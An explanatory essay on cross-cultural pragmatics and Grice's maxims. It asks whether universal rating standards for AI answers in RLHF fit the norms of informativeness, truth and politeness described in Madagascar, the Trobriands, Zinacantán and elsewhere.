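# Cross-cultural differences in politeness and informativeness as a problem for universal ratings of AI answers

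## What do raters of AI answers judge, and which norms of conversation do they rely on?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a user's prompt. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a large body of writing. They then adjust it so that its answers suit its users, and many do this using ratings from people paid to mark which answers are better. These ratings depend on ideas about what makes a good contribution to a conversation. An answer should be true, clear and suitably polite, and it should tell the asker enough without going on too long.

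Researchers in pragmatics, the study of how people use and understand language in context, have long disputed whether people everywhere hold these ideas. Since the 1970s, some anthropologists and linguists have argued that communities differ in how much a speaker should say, how plainly, and how politely. Others have replied that the underlying principles are the same and only their application varies. A developer who applies the same rating criteria to answers for all users is using a universal rating standard, and how well that standard serves them depends partly on which side is right.

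### From a rater's choice to a model's answers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model that only continued the text it received, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Laboratories have since changed many details, and some now use AI models as raters alongside people, but comparing answers is still a common part of the procedure.

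OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. For each prompt, a contractor gave four to nine answers an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it gave harmful advice or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. The contractor then ranked the answers from best to worst. Each ranking yields preference pairs, which record which of two answers to the same prompt the rater preferred. Four answers yield six pairs, and nine yield 36.

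The next step is to fit a reward model to the pairs. A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score. The fitting relies on a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a rater will prefer A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. During fitting, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31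 if the rater chose B, so a choice of B pushes the scores together much harder than a choice of A pushes them apart.

Only the differences between scores matter here. Adding 5 to every score changes nothing, so Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero point by convention. The score also depends only on the prompt and the answer, as the formula has no term for the rater or the user.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI subtracted a small penalty when an answer became much more likely than it had been before this stage, to keep the model from learning to write odd texts that happen to score well. The penalty was about 0.09 points for an answer that had become a hundred times more likely. This stage used about 31,000 prompts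 and no human labels, so the raters' judgments reached the language model only through the scores. Even so, OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

The rater in this process decides which reply is better but is not the person who asked the question. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that raters must infer what the user wanted from the prompt alone and may get it wrong. To save money, only one contractor judged most of the comparisons. Where OpenAI measured agreement between contractors, they agreed about 73 per cent of the time.

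Other laboratories have broken the judgement into parts. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes DeepMind's work on a dialogue system called Sparrow. Before choosing among several replies, raters marked whether each one was plausible and whether the accompanying evidence supported it. In a separate task, they tried to lead Sparrow into breaking a written rule, such as a rule against making assumptions about the user.

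### Grice's account of conversation

The usual vocabulary for what makes a contribution to a conversation good or bad comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who set it out in lectures at Harvard in 1967. He wanted to explain how people mean more than they say. In an example from *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975), a driver standing beside a stopped car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The driver will assume that the garage is open and sells petrol, though the passer-by has said neither. Grice called such an inferred meaning an implicature.

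Grice's explanation starts from the cooperative principle, under which speakers should make the contribution that the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. He placed four groups of more specific rules, called maxims, under this principle.

Under Quantity, speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more. Someone who asks when the last train leaves wants a time, not "tonight" or the whole timetable. (Grice had doubts about the rule against saying too much, since doing so might only waste time, or relevance might already cover it.) Under Quality, speakers should try to say what is true. They should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for, so a passer-by who does not know the way to the station should neither lie nor guess. Relation has one maxim, "Be relevant", so a question about trains should not be answered with a remark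 about the weather. Manner concerns how speakers say things. They should be clear, which means avoiding obscurity and ambiguity, being brief, and putting things in order. Good directions, for example, list the turnings in the order in which the driver will reach them.

The remark about the garage would be irrelevant if the passer-by knew the garage was shut, and the driver has no reason to think the passer-by is being unhelpful. So the driver can infer that the passer-by thinks the garage is, or at least may be, open, and expects the driver to see this. A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, for example by adding "but I doubt it's open on a Sunday."

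Speakers often fail to follow a maxim, and Grice distinguished several ways of doing so because they affect the hearer differently. A liar quietly violates the maxim of quality and misleads the hearer. Someone who says "my lips are sealed" opts out. In other cases, quantity clashes with quality. A person who wants to know where a friend lives, and hears only "somewhere in the South of France", will conclude that the speaker does not know the town and gave less detail to avoid making a claim without evidence.

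Grice was most interested in flouting, where a speaker breaks a maxim so openly that the hearer notices and looks for a reason. For example, a teacher writing a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher plainly knows more and knows that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy. Irony flouts quality, as when someone says "X is a fine friend" of a man who has just betrayed him. A guest at a tea party who responds to an insulting remark about a third person by praising the weather flouts relation and signals that the remark was out of place. A reviewer who writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" close to the score of a song flouts manner, and readers will think the singing was dreadful.

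Grice asked why hearers should expect speakers to follow the maxims. He granted that people learn the habit in childhood and keep it, but he found this answer dull and wanted to show that the practice is reasonable. He compared conversation to practical cooperation: if you are helping me mend a car and I need four screws, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six. For a time he thought of conversation as a kind of contract, but he gave that up because quarrels and letters did not fit. He settled on the argument that anyone who cares about the central goals of conversation, such as exchanging information or influencing others, has an interest in talk that broadly follows the maxims, though he was not certain he could complete it. He also admitted that he had written the maxims as if the purpose of talk were a maximally effective exchange of information, which he thought too narrow.

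Grice therefore did not offer the maxims as a description of customs, in England or anywhere else. The anthropologist Elinor Keenan had reported that speakers of Malagasy regularly give less information than their listeners want. In her reply, *Grice and Universality*, the linguist Ellen Prince (1982) observes that Grice never claimed the maxims were universal and argues that they would be "silly" as descriptions of how Anglo-Saxons behave. She reads a maxim as an inferential principle, an assumption that hearers use to work out what a speaker means, whether or not speakers usually comply with it. A norm of conduct, by contrast, is a local expectation about how one ought to speak, and breaching it draws criticism. The two are easy to confuse because Grice phrased the maxims as commands. Schwellenbach (2025), in *Revising and extending Gricean maxims*, objects to the phrasing for this reason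 and restates the maxims as expectations that people bring to a conversation.

### The maxims as rating criteria

OpenAI published part of the instructions its contractors followed when judging the finished InstructGPT models. Ouyang and colleagues adapted the headings, "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", from earlier work on AI assistants, but most of the detail under the first two has a close counterpart in Grice's work.

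| What the instructions ask for | Nearest counterpart in Grice |
|---|---|
| Help the user to solve the task | Quantity: enough information |
| No long or rambling answers, no repetition of the question | Quantity: no more than the exchange requires; manner: brevity |
| No clear falsehoods or invented details | Quality: nothing the speaker believes false |
| No information of doubtful authenticity | Quality: adequate evidence |
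| Answer the question the user meant, even if the user phrased it badly | Relation |
| Clear language | Manner |
| Kindness, respect and consideration | None of the four maxims |
| In borderline cases, the answer you would rather get from a customer assistant | None of the four maxims |

In the rating task, these principles have become norms of conduct. An answer that is too long or too vague gets a lower rank, and the rater need not consider what its length or vagueness might convey. Some researchers adopt this use of Grice openly. In *Not What, But How* (2026), an audit of language models' answers, a judge marks whether each answer adheres to each maxim. The paper describes the maxims as normative, as communicative obligations, and adds that they do not directly extend to humour or sarcasm. Yet Grice introduced flouting partly to explain irony. A checklist of this sort leaves out most of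 the inference for which he designed the maxims.

Users seem to apply the maxims in much the same way. *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (2021) reports preliminary evidence that people judge AI systems by all four maxims, sometimes explicitly. It also finds that people do not treat the system as an equal, and proposes an additional maxim under which the human takes priority. So raters who penalise irrelevant or long-winded answers are probably applying a standard that users share. It is harder to decide what counts as long-winded, because Grice's phrase "as informative as is required" does not specify an amount. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the maxims cannot guide a conversational agent without an understanding of how they apply in a particular domain.

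The maxims also have no built-in order of importance. Grice thought that people forgive a long-winded speaker more readily than a dishonest one. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Such choices can affect how a model answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT said the outcome could not be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would very likely burst. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, or openness about what one does not know. They did not test this, but it is plausible that the instruction influenced the raters' choices, the reward model learned the pattern, and the language model then hedged even where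 the answer was obvious.

The instructions make some allowance for differences between countries in what words refer to. They ask for sensitivity to "internationality", and explain that "football" should not mean American football and that "the president" need not be the president of the United States. The published excerpt makes no similar allowance for differences in how directly people disagree or how much information they volunteer. Its examples of helpful behaviour include warnings against saying too much but none against saying too little.

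Grice left politeness outside his four groups of maxims because he hoped to tie those groups to the particular purposes of talk. He mentions "Be polite" as one of several aesthetic, social or moral maxims that speakers also normally observe and that can also give rise to implicatures. Later linguists built theories of politeness on the idea of face, the public self-image that a person claims in an interaction. Schwellenbach would add a fifth principle, social conformity, meaning that an utterance should suit the culture, the register and the person addressed; she keeps it distinct from politeness. Raters cannot set politeness apart in this way, because they give one ranking and must place an accurate but curt answer above or below one that is warmer and less exact.

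Jenny Thomas's *Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Failure* (1983) distinguishes two ways in which listeners misunderstand what foreign-language speakers mean by an utterance. In pragmalinguistic failure, the speaker does not know what force a form of words carries. Russian speakers use *konechno*, "of course", as a warm yes, but an English speaker who asks whether a restaurant is good and hears "of course" may feel that the question was stupid. A teacher can correct this kind of failure much as a teacher corrects grammar. Sociopragmatic failure comes from judging the social situation differently, such as how large a favour is, how close two people are, or which subjects one may raise. For example, a newcomer might ask a colleague in faultless English what the colleague earns. Thomas held that teachers should discuss such cases with learners and not simply correct them, since the learner's judgement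 may rest on values that the learner has no reason to give up.

A rating records both kinds of judgement in a single choice. OpenAI's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and of the 19 who answered a survey, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. They worked on data that was more than 96 per cent English, and OpenAI had selected them partly for how closely their rankings agreed with those of its own researchers. They probably know what English phrases convey, but their sense of how much to tell a stranger, or how bluntly to correct one, may come from their own community, from the written instructions, or from a guess at what a Californian employer wants. It is therefore unclear whose sense of what a situation calls for is recorded in ratings used to train a model for users everywhere.

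## Do Malagasy speakers follow a norm of informativeness?

The best-known evidence that communities differ in how much a speaker ought to say comes from the highlands of Madagascar. Elinor Keenan, who later published as Elinor Ochs, did fieldwork there around 1970 and compared the talk she heard with Grice's maxims. *The universality of conversational postulates* (Keenan, 1976) reports that speakers regularly gave less information than the other person needed, even when they had more.

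Keenan objected that Grice's maxims are "presented as universal in application". Senft (2008), a linguist who worked in Papua New Guinea, repeats this phrase in his own criticism of Grice. Keenan still thought Grice's account useful, provided that researchers compared societies carefully before relying on it.

### The village and the examples

Keenan had introduced the village two years earlier in *Norm-Makers, Norm-Breakers*, a paper on how its men and women speak. Namoizamanga was a hamlet of 24 households in the Vakinankaratra area of the southern central plateau. Its people recognised a historical link with the Merina, the dominant group on the plateau, but kept a separate identity, partly because the Merina had conquered the area in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and taken people north as slaves. Many of the slaves returned after the French abolished slavery. Villagers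 spoke of that time with difficulty and embarrassment, and almost never used the word *andevo* ("slave"), a grave insult.

Keenan worked as an ethnographer, listening to everyday conversations rather than running experiments, so "regularly" is her judgement and not a count.

In one of Keenan's examples, A asks, "Where is your mother?" and B replies that she is either in the house or at the market. A listener in London would probably conclude that B does not know which, because someone who knew would say. Keenan reports that Malagasy listeners do not usually draw this conclusion. In her view, they do not regard meeting other people's need for information as a basic norm, so they do not infer from a vague answer that the speaker knows no more.

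In another example, A asks how to open a door, and B replies that it won't open if one doesn't open it from the inside. Keenan points out that B doesn't make the stronger statement that the door will open if one does open it from the inside. This is the weaker of the two examples, because an English speaker could easily say "It won't open unless you do it from the inside", and most people would walk round to the other side without feeling they had learned too little.

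Keenan offers two reasons why people withhold information. The first is prestige. In a small village, most news soon becomes common knowledge and people are eager for anything new, so a person with news has some standing over the others for as long as they know that he or she has it. This makes the person reluctant to share it. The second reason is fear of blame. Speakers are answerable if a definite claim proves wrong or causes trouble, but an answer like "in the house or at the market" commits them to very little.

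Keenan says that Malagasy speakers do follow the maxim of quantity when information is easy to get, presumably because hiding what anyone can find out by looking brings no prestige. Expectations of informativeness also vary with the topic, the relationship between the two people, and whether the speaker is a man or a woman.

In the earlier paper, Keenan (1974) focuses mainly on the difference between the sexes. She identifies a norm against directly affronting other people and finds that women often break it. Women dominate situations that call for directness, while men dominate those where indirectness is desirable. The clearest example of men's indirect speech is *kabary*, the formal oratory at weddings, funerals and political meetings. According to Wells (2018), in *Moving Words, Managing Freedom*, high-status elder men have historically reserved the right to perform it for themselves.

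Although the women were direct, Keenan treated the village as having a norm against affront that some people often broke. Her critic Ellen Prince argues for treating the maxim of quantity similarly.

### Prince's reply

Prince had no Malagasy evidence of her own, but she argues that Keenan's examples, properly read, cannot be explained without the maxim of quantity. In her view, people can regularly break a maxim and still have it, as English speakers do when they flout one, so she asks whether hearers draw inferences from the breach. She allows that even a community that always broke a maxim could still have it, as long as its members drew inferences from the breaches.

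Keenan does not say what A believed after hearing B's answer about the door. Prince assumes that A now had some idea of how to open it, because Keenan would surely have mentioned so striking a difference if A had been none the wiser. Yet A could not have got this idea from logic alone. "If you don't try from the inside, it won't open" does not entail that it will open if you do. The statement would be just as true of a door that was permanently sealed. (Prince reads "open it from the inside" as "try to open it from the inside", since otherwise Keenan's stronger statement would say only that the door opens if one opens it.)

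Prince reconstructs A's reasoning in logical notation. In words, it runs as follows:

1. B knows that if one does not try from the inside, the door will not open.
2. This is logically equivalent to saying that B knows that at least one of two things is true: one tries from the inside, or the door does not open.
3. If B knew that both were true, so that one tries from the inside and the door still does not open, B should have made that stronger statement. B did not, so A concludes, by the maxim of quantity, that B does not know this.
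4. For all B knows, then, it is not the case that one tries from the inside and the door stays shut.
5. This is logically equivalent to saying that, for all B knows, the door will open if one tries from the inside.

Only step 3 goes beyond logic. English speakers take the same step when they hear "You'll eat your spinach or I'll hit you". In logic, "or" allows both to be true, but a child who ate the spinach and was hit anyway would be surprised.

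The conclusion in step 5, "For all B knows, it will open", could be true even if B had no idea how the door worked. To conclude that the door does open from the inside, A must also assume that B knows whether it does. Prince makes this assumption at the outset, since an answer from someone who knew nothing more would have no bearing on Keenan's claim. She argues that Malagasy speakers seem to draw the same inferences as English speakers and that the maxim can explain both cases, though she does not claim to have proved that Malagasy speakers have the maxim. Anyone who thinks they lack it still needs to show that they reach the conclusion in some other way.

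The example of the mother looks harder for Prince, because Keenan says outright that hearers do not make the usual inference. Prince's answer relies on Keenan's remark that withholding news brings prestige as long as people know that one has it. B gains prestige only if A realises that B could have said more and chose not to. A can realise this only by comparing B's answer with a fully informative one, and that comparison uses the maxim of quantity. So A does draw an inference, though not the one a Londoner would draw. A infers that B is keeping something back and, for the moment, has the upper hand.

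Prince explains the exception for readily available information in the same way. Refusing to tell people what they can easily find out would impress nobody, so a speaker would gain nothing by breaking the maxim.

This explains withholding for prestige well, because people who want prestige need others to notice that they are holding back. It works less well for fear of blame, which Prince does not discuss. People who want to avoid blame have no such need and may prefer to look as if they have nothing to tell. If B is vague for that reason, A may be unable to tell whether B knows where the mother is, which is close to what Keenan reported.

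English speakers also sometimes expect a speaker to withhold information. Fox (2014), in *Cancelling the Maxim of Quantity*, recalls Grice's example of a treasure hunt. If a parent says that the prize is either in the garden or in the attic, the children do not infer from "or" that the parent doesn't know where it is, because they assume the parent will not tell them everything. Perhaps Malagasy villagers reason just as English speakers do, and differ only in how often they expect speakers to withhold information.

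A calculation with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that B knows where the mother is, and that people who do not know always give the vague answer. If only one in 20 people who do know also give it, then after hearing it A can be about 95 per cent sure that B does not know. If half of those who know give it, A can be only about 67 per cent sure. A reasons the same way in both cases but from a different estimate of how people behave. So even if people everywhere reason from the same principle, local habits will affect what they can infer from a vague answer.

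### What would show that a community lacked the maxim?

If people can have a maxim and still break it constantly, what would show that they lack it? Other critics had already complained that Grice's terms were so vague that a hearer could derive almost anything from almost anything. Prince accepts that Grice supplied only the basis for a theory, and she describes in some detail what a community without the maxim of quantity would be like.

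People in a society without the maxim of informativeness would conclude from "Some people left early" that at least two people did, but not that anyone stayed. The sentence is literally true even if everyone left early. English speakers infer "not all" because they expect a speaker who knew that everyone had left to say so. Similarly, people without the maxim would conclude from "John has one leg" only that he has at least one. If someone offered them five dollars for mowing the lawn, they would not infer that they would get nothing if they didn't mow it.

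Prince says that proving the maxim is not universal would require finding a community where people draw none of these inferences. Keenan's evidence falls far short of this. However, Prince reports no judgements by Malagasy speakers about sentences of this kind, so the test remained a proposal. She also wondered at what age Malagasy children realise that someone is withholding information, and when they learn that this is meant to confer prestige.

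Later work on "or" casts some doubt on the test itself. Fox challenged Grice's explanation of "not both" with a game show whose host knows where the money is and gives a hint, such as that it is in the red box or the blue box. The contestants do not conclude that the host is ignorant, because they know that hosts withhold information, but they still tend to conclude that the money is not in both boxes. Zumchak and Schwarz, in *Gricean views of exhaustification*, find a gap in one proposed solution and argue that either of two ways of closing it departs from Grice's original view.

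The inference from "some" to "not all" is usually explained the same way as the inference from "or" to "not both". If people can infer "not both" without expecting the speaker to be fully informative, they may be able to infer "not all" as well. A community could then pass Prince's test without expecting speakers to be informative.

### Inference and conduct

Much of this dispute comes from reading the maxims in two ways, as norms for how people should speak and as assumptions hearers use to infer what speakers mean. Haviland's *Minimal Maxims*, a study of conversation in southern Mexico, includes both readings when it says the maxims describe how people "ought (or will at least be assumed)" to speak. Keenan's evidence is mostly about what speakers in Madagascar ought to do, or at least what they can decline to do without losing face. Prince defends the maxim as something hearers assume and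 use.

In a survey of universals in semantics, von Fintel and Matthewson ask whether people everywhere obey Grice's maxims. On Prince's account, people everywhere could use the maxims to work out what others mean even if some people don't obey them.

Prince's argument relies on the prestige that speakers gain by withholding news, because withholding can impress only a hearer who notices it. But this prestige also supports Keenan's claim about conduct. If the villagers had thought that a good speaker tells people what they want to know, someone who obviously kept news back should have seemed rude or unhelpful, yet Keenan reports that such a person gained standing. Prince's reply does not dispute this observation, and her treatment of the mother example depends on it.

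So both could be right. The villagers could use the maxim of quantity to recognise that a speaker is holding back, but see nothing wrong with it.

### Later work on Malagasy speech

Keenan's observations are more than 50 years old and come from one hamlet. They also depend on an outsider's reading of what the villagers had in mind, particularly in the example of the mother, which is meant to show that hearers did *not* infer something. Keesing (1989), in *Exotic Readings of Cultural Texts*, warns that anthropologists may misconstrue what people say because they have only a partial command of the language and because they bring their own theories. Keenan, however, knew Malagasy well enough to write *Becoming a competent speaker of Malagasy* (Keenan and Ochs, 1979) with the linguist Edward Keenan, a guide to what a speaker of a Western European language must learn to speak it competently. It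 covers the conditions on using speech as well as the language itself.

More recent fieldwork supports Keenan's point about blame, at least for public speaking. Wells spent 22 months in several Malagasy cities and in Paris studying kabary and slam poetry. Blame, or *tsiny* in Malagasy, can come from God, ancestors, family or community, and people have associated it with crop failure, illness and even death. All speech risks tsiny, especially public speech, and many speakers find it unthinkable to begin without an apology, which is often the longest part of a kabary. Orators also mark traditional sayings with *hono*, "I've heard", which presents the words as someone else's.

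This fits Keenan's claim that people are wary of committing themselves, but it is not direct evidence about everyday answers. Wells cautions that the images of speech in kabary refer to kabary itself and do not express a general view of language. The apology also lets orators show off, since they use some of their best proverbs to explain how unworthy they are to speak.

Wells also found that the division between men and women was changing. Elder men still did nearly all the speaking at family ceremonies, but kabary classes and contests had become especially popular with women and young people. All the participants in a class Wells attended in the capital, Antananarivo, were women, and a woman won a contest there in 2015.

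People in the capital also disagreed about the value of indirect speech. *To Be a Developed Nation is to Speak as a Developed Nation* (Jackson, 2006) describes the speeches of Marc Ravalomanana, a yogurt magnate who became president with the help of American campaign advisers. Ravalomanana used short, direct statements where earlier politicians had used proverbs and the passive voice. Some politicians whom Jackson studied thought the older style corrupted the message and let speakers hide behind words. Most residents outside the elite thought instead that a skilful, winding speech let citizens follow the speaker's thinking, and so gave them an idea of how he would make decisions in private.

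Cartoonists mocked Ravalomanana's direct style as the mark of an egotist. Jackson connects this reaction with Keenan's 1974 observation that people associated directness with children and with things contrary to tradition. Yet Ravalomanana won, and *To tell it directly or not* (Jackson 2009) describes the imported and older styles as competing in urban politics. We therefore can't assume that people in Madagascar today share one view of directness, or that it is the view Keenan found in Namoizamanga.

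Jackson and Wells studied oratory and poetry, and neither set out to test whether people who know where someone's mother is will say so. An orator who avoids the point may also be doing something quite different from a neighbour who withholds a fact, because the audience at a wedding usually knows why the speaker is there and can enjoy an indirect speech.

### How much should a rater expect an answer to say?

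Raters apply the maxim of quantity as a norm of conduct. Suppose someone asks a company's AI assistant where a parcel is, and the assistant has the tracking record but replies, "It is either at the depot or on the van." Raters from many communities may understand this answer in the same way, and may even suspect that the assistant could have been more specific. They still have to decide whether that is a fault and how serious it is. Prince's account does not help them decide, because it explains how hearers use an expectation of informativeness but not how much information a speaker should give. Raters may therefore disagree about which of two answers says enough, even if the maxim of quantity is a universal inferential principle.

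Raters from a place like Namoizamanga would not necessarily prefer vague answers. Prestige gives speakers a reason to withhold information, but their listeners still want it. Someone who would keep news from a neighbour might be annoyed if a chatbot withheld information from them. Keenan's exception for readily available information may also apply, since users could well think of a computer's information as open to anyone who asks. People also do not treat an AI system as an equal in conversation, so they may not accept it withholding information from them to gain prestige.

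Fear of blame might carry over more easily to ratings of AI answers. A rater who thinks definite claims are risky could see a cautious answer as responsible, while another rater finds it merely evasive. But this is a guess. Keenan studied neighbors who would remember who had told them what, and a user may not care whether an answer exposes a machine to blame.

A developer who hired Malagasy raters to represent the Malagasy norm would also have to decide whose norm to use, because expectations differ among Malagasy speakers in ways that a record of nationality doesn't show. Even within a hamlet of 24 households, what people expected of a speaker depended on the topic, on how the speaker and listener were related, and on whether the speaker was a man or a woman.

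## Do other communities depart from norms of truth, clarity and informativeness?

Madagascar is the best-known case, but fieldworkers in the Pacific, Mexico, Australia and Central America have also described talk that seems to break Grice's maxims of quality, manner or quantity. Most learned the local language and worked from conversations they heard or recorded. For each community, it helps to ask whether listeners still use the maxim to work out what a speaker means, and whether anyone criticises a speaker who breaks it.

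### Speech that nobody vouches for

Senft (2008) makes the boldest claim, arguing in *The Case* that the maxims of quality and manner are "more or less irrelevant" to speakers of Kilivila, the language of the Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea. Senft, a linguist, has spent 40 months among the islanders.

The islanders have names for eight varieties of speech. The everyday one is *biga sopa*, which Senft translates as joking, lying or indirect speech, and describes as speech that the speaker does not vouch for. People use it in gossip, small talk, flirtation and public debate. It is often deliberately vague, so if a listener seems insulted, the speaker can call the remark *sopa*, something not really meant. Etiquette then forbids the listener to take offence, and one who does so anyway loses face. People can therefore try out risky arguments, mock each other and mention things that are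 otherwise taboo.

Speakers who want others to hold them to their words must announce it with a formula that means "Now I will speak true language!" The islanders call this *biga mokwita* (true speech) or *biga pe'ula* (heavy speech). True speech is rare because the speaker can no longer pass an insult off as a joke. Senft reports that an insulted listener may even hire an expert in black magic to poison or bewitch the speaker. People assume true speech without an announcement in lawsuits, in mourning, when telling myths and when counting yams at harvest. Lying on these occasions is unwise, because litigants who lie lose their case and too many people watch the yam count for a lie to go unnoticed.

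Senft holds that truth is generally irrelevant everywhere else, but the evidence in the article supports a weaker claim. Senft thinks that most everyday remarks are probably true. Listeners who doubt a remark can check it with other people, or challenge it by calling out "*Sopa!*" or "Liar!" A speaker who laughs or stays silent concedes the point, while one who stands by the remark can answer "True by God!" The article ends with a transcript of boys aged six to nine boasting about who made whom cry in a fight they staged on the beach. One accuses another of lying, and the other replies, "Not at all, you lie!", which suggests that truth matters to them.

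Trobriand listeners still work out what speakers mean. A remark can insult them only if they have some idea of what it would mean if said seriously. Senft accepts that they infer speakers' intentions, but adds that the speaker can always dispute the inference and that listeners know this when they make it. Trobriand speakers are held responsible for unusually little of what they say. This is a norm of conduct, though it should also make listeners more careful about what they believe.

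Stephen Levinson, a linguist who has developed Grice's theory, answered Keenan in a footnote to *Presumptive Meanings* (2000). He suggested that practices like those she described belong to particular kinds of talk, and have their effect because they depart from what Grice's principles lead people to expect. Senft doubts that this could explain *biga sopa*, which is the ordinary way of talking on the Trobriands. His objection is fair against the claim about particular kinds of talk, but weaker against the claim about expectations, since people can use an expectation even if speakers often fail to meet it, as Prince argued about Malagasy. Senft gives no figures on how often Trobrianders act on a casual remark without checking it, for instance by walking to the garden where a neighbour says they will find someone. Such figures would help in judging his objection.

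### Guarded talk in Zinacantán

In Zinacantán, a Maya community in the highlands of Chiapas, Mexico, people keep their affairs from their neighbours. Haviland gives examples in Tzotzil, the local language, some transcribed from recordings and others reconstructed. People who meet on a path and are asked where they are going often answer, "I'm going nowhere." Someone coming home may admit to having visited someone but, when asked whose house it was, will say only "Over up yonder." Even visitors who have come to ask for something begin by saying that they have nothing to say.

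Some of the lies are planned. When the son of one of Haviland's friends broke his leg during a long and complicated courtship, rumours spread that he had lost the leg, or had tried to shoot himself because his fiancée had run off. The family told everyone in the house, including Haviland, to say if asked that the son was well now and could walk a little, though he was in considerable pain and could not walk at all.

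Zinacantecs expect understatement and correct for it. If a flower seller back from market says "They sold a little", listeners understand that the whole load has gone. "They didn't sell" suggests that the seller made a profit but may have brought some flowers home. No seller ever gives a wholly positive answer. An outsider who took these answers literally would think the flower trade was in a terrible state, but a neighbour gets fairly close to the truth.

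Haviland concludes that the maxim of quantity still holds in Zinacantán. Outsiders wrongly expect people from different households to want to help each other with information. Zinacantecs treat anyone from another household as a potential spy, and they may ask where you are going mainly to let you know they are watching, or to see which lie you will tell.

People elsewhere can be just as unhelpful. In Chicago in 1978, Haviland heard a student ask a bus driver which bus went to International House. "The 'A' bus," said the driver, who drove the "A" bus and was standing in its doorway. His answer was true, but it implied that the "A" bus was a different one, because a helpful driver would have told her to get on. She was misled because she assumed he was following the maxim of quantity, and he was less cooperative than she expected. If Chicago bus drivers were known for such unhelpful answers,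 she might have asked another question.

How much an answer tells someone also depends on what they already know. In one of Haviland's examples, a man comes to see a village elder, and the elder's wife says that he has "gone on a visit". A caller who knows that the elder is helping to settle a dispute over an elopement can infer that he is with the girl's father and will be gone for some time. Any other caller learns only that the elder is out and that it would be better not to ask more. Haviland considers rewording the maxim of quantity so that speakers should say enough to let others infer what they know. William Hanks, a linguistic anthropologist, called this "pernicious circularity", because the maxim is supposed to explain how people make such inferences.

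In Haviland's longest example, even someone who has come to deliver news holds some of it back. On Good Friday in 1985, some drunk men shot three women who were on their way to the corn mill. A local politician, whose wife was one of the wounded, went to tell the parents of another. He hoped to win the parents' support against the gunmen, although the parents belonged to the opposing party. Their daughter-in-law came out to meet him. He did not mention that the gunmen belonged to that party too, and she reacted as if the shooting were news to her, although she turned out to have heard at least rumours. Each was trying to find out how much the other knew before saying more.

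### Gossip on a Pacific atoll

On Nukulaelae, a Polynesian atoll in the central Pacific, people telling gossip often briefly withhold information their listeners need. Besnier (1989), in *Information withholding as a manipulative and collusive strategy in Nukulaelae gossip*, describes a sequence of three turns. In an invented example, the teller says, "And then he went to see her again," a listener asks, "Who?" and the teller replies, "The schoolteacher."

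Besnier finds that leaving out the name keeps the teller in control of the conversation and draws the listeners in. Once they have asked for the name, they have helped to produce the gossip and can hardly claim that they were only listening.

Unlike Keenan's villagers, gossips on Nukulaelae withhold news for only one conversational turn. This depends on listeners noticing that they have heard too little and wanting the rest, so it supports the maxim of quantity as a principle people use to draw inferences. It also shows that saying too little can be good storytelling. Besnier notes that withholding news this way would threaten someone's face in other settings.

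### Asking without a direct question

Aboriginal people throughout Australia speak varieties of English known as Aboriginal English. The linguist Diana Eades writes in a short introduction, *Aboriginal English*, that these varieties have their own features of accent, grammar, vocabulary and language use. She did much of her research in south-east Queensland, where she studied how people get information from one another.

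A common way to ask something is to state what one already thinks and let the other person confirm it or not. The University of Western Australia's *10 ways Aboriginal Australians made English their own* gives the example "That's your Auntie?", which speakers of Aboriginal English are likely to prefer to "Is that your Auntie?" Eades also found that people in south-east Queensland ask only indirectly about someone's reasons for doing something. Someone who wants a lift may ask a car's owner "You going to town?" instead of openly requesting one, and the owner can reply "Might be later" without openly refusing.

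Unlike Keenan's examples, which concern what people must tell others, these concern what people may ask. A direct question about someone's motives may be rude even if it is clear. The car's owner has to infer from a question about plans that someone may want a lift, much as Grice's driver infers that the garage is open. So Aboriginal speakers seem to rely heavily on the kind of inference Grice described.

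Police officers and courts have misunderstood these ways of asking and answering. In *The case for Condren*, Eades (1993) analysed a police interview in which an Aboriginal man had allegedly confessed to murder. She found that the supposed confession rested on a misreading of how Aboriginal people ask and answer questions. A "yes", for example, may only be a courtesy to the questioner. A handbook based on her work, *Aboriginal English in the Courts*, accompanied a project to train people to help with communication in court. The officers and the man could all draw inferences from what others said, but people can still misunderstand each other when they have different assumptions about what a question is for.

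### Lies told in good faith

Under Grice's maxim of quality, speakers need only *try* to say what is true, so an honest mistake does not violate it. If a neighbour tells you that the shop is open and you find it shut, you will probably not call the neighbour a liar unless you think they knew it was shut.

Danziger (2010), in *On trying and lying*, reports that the Mopan Maya of eastern Central America treat a false statement as a blameworthy lie whether or not the speaker knew it was false. Their account of how to interpret what people say does not refer to the speaker's intentions.

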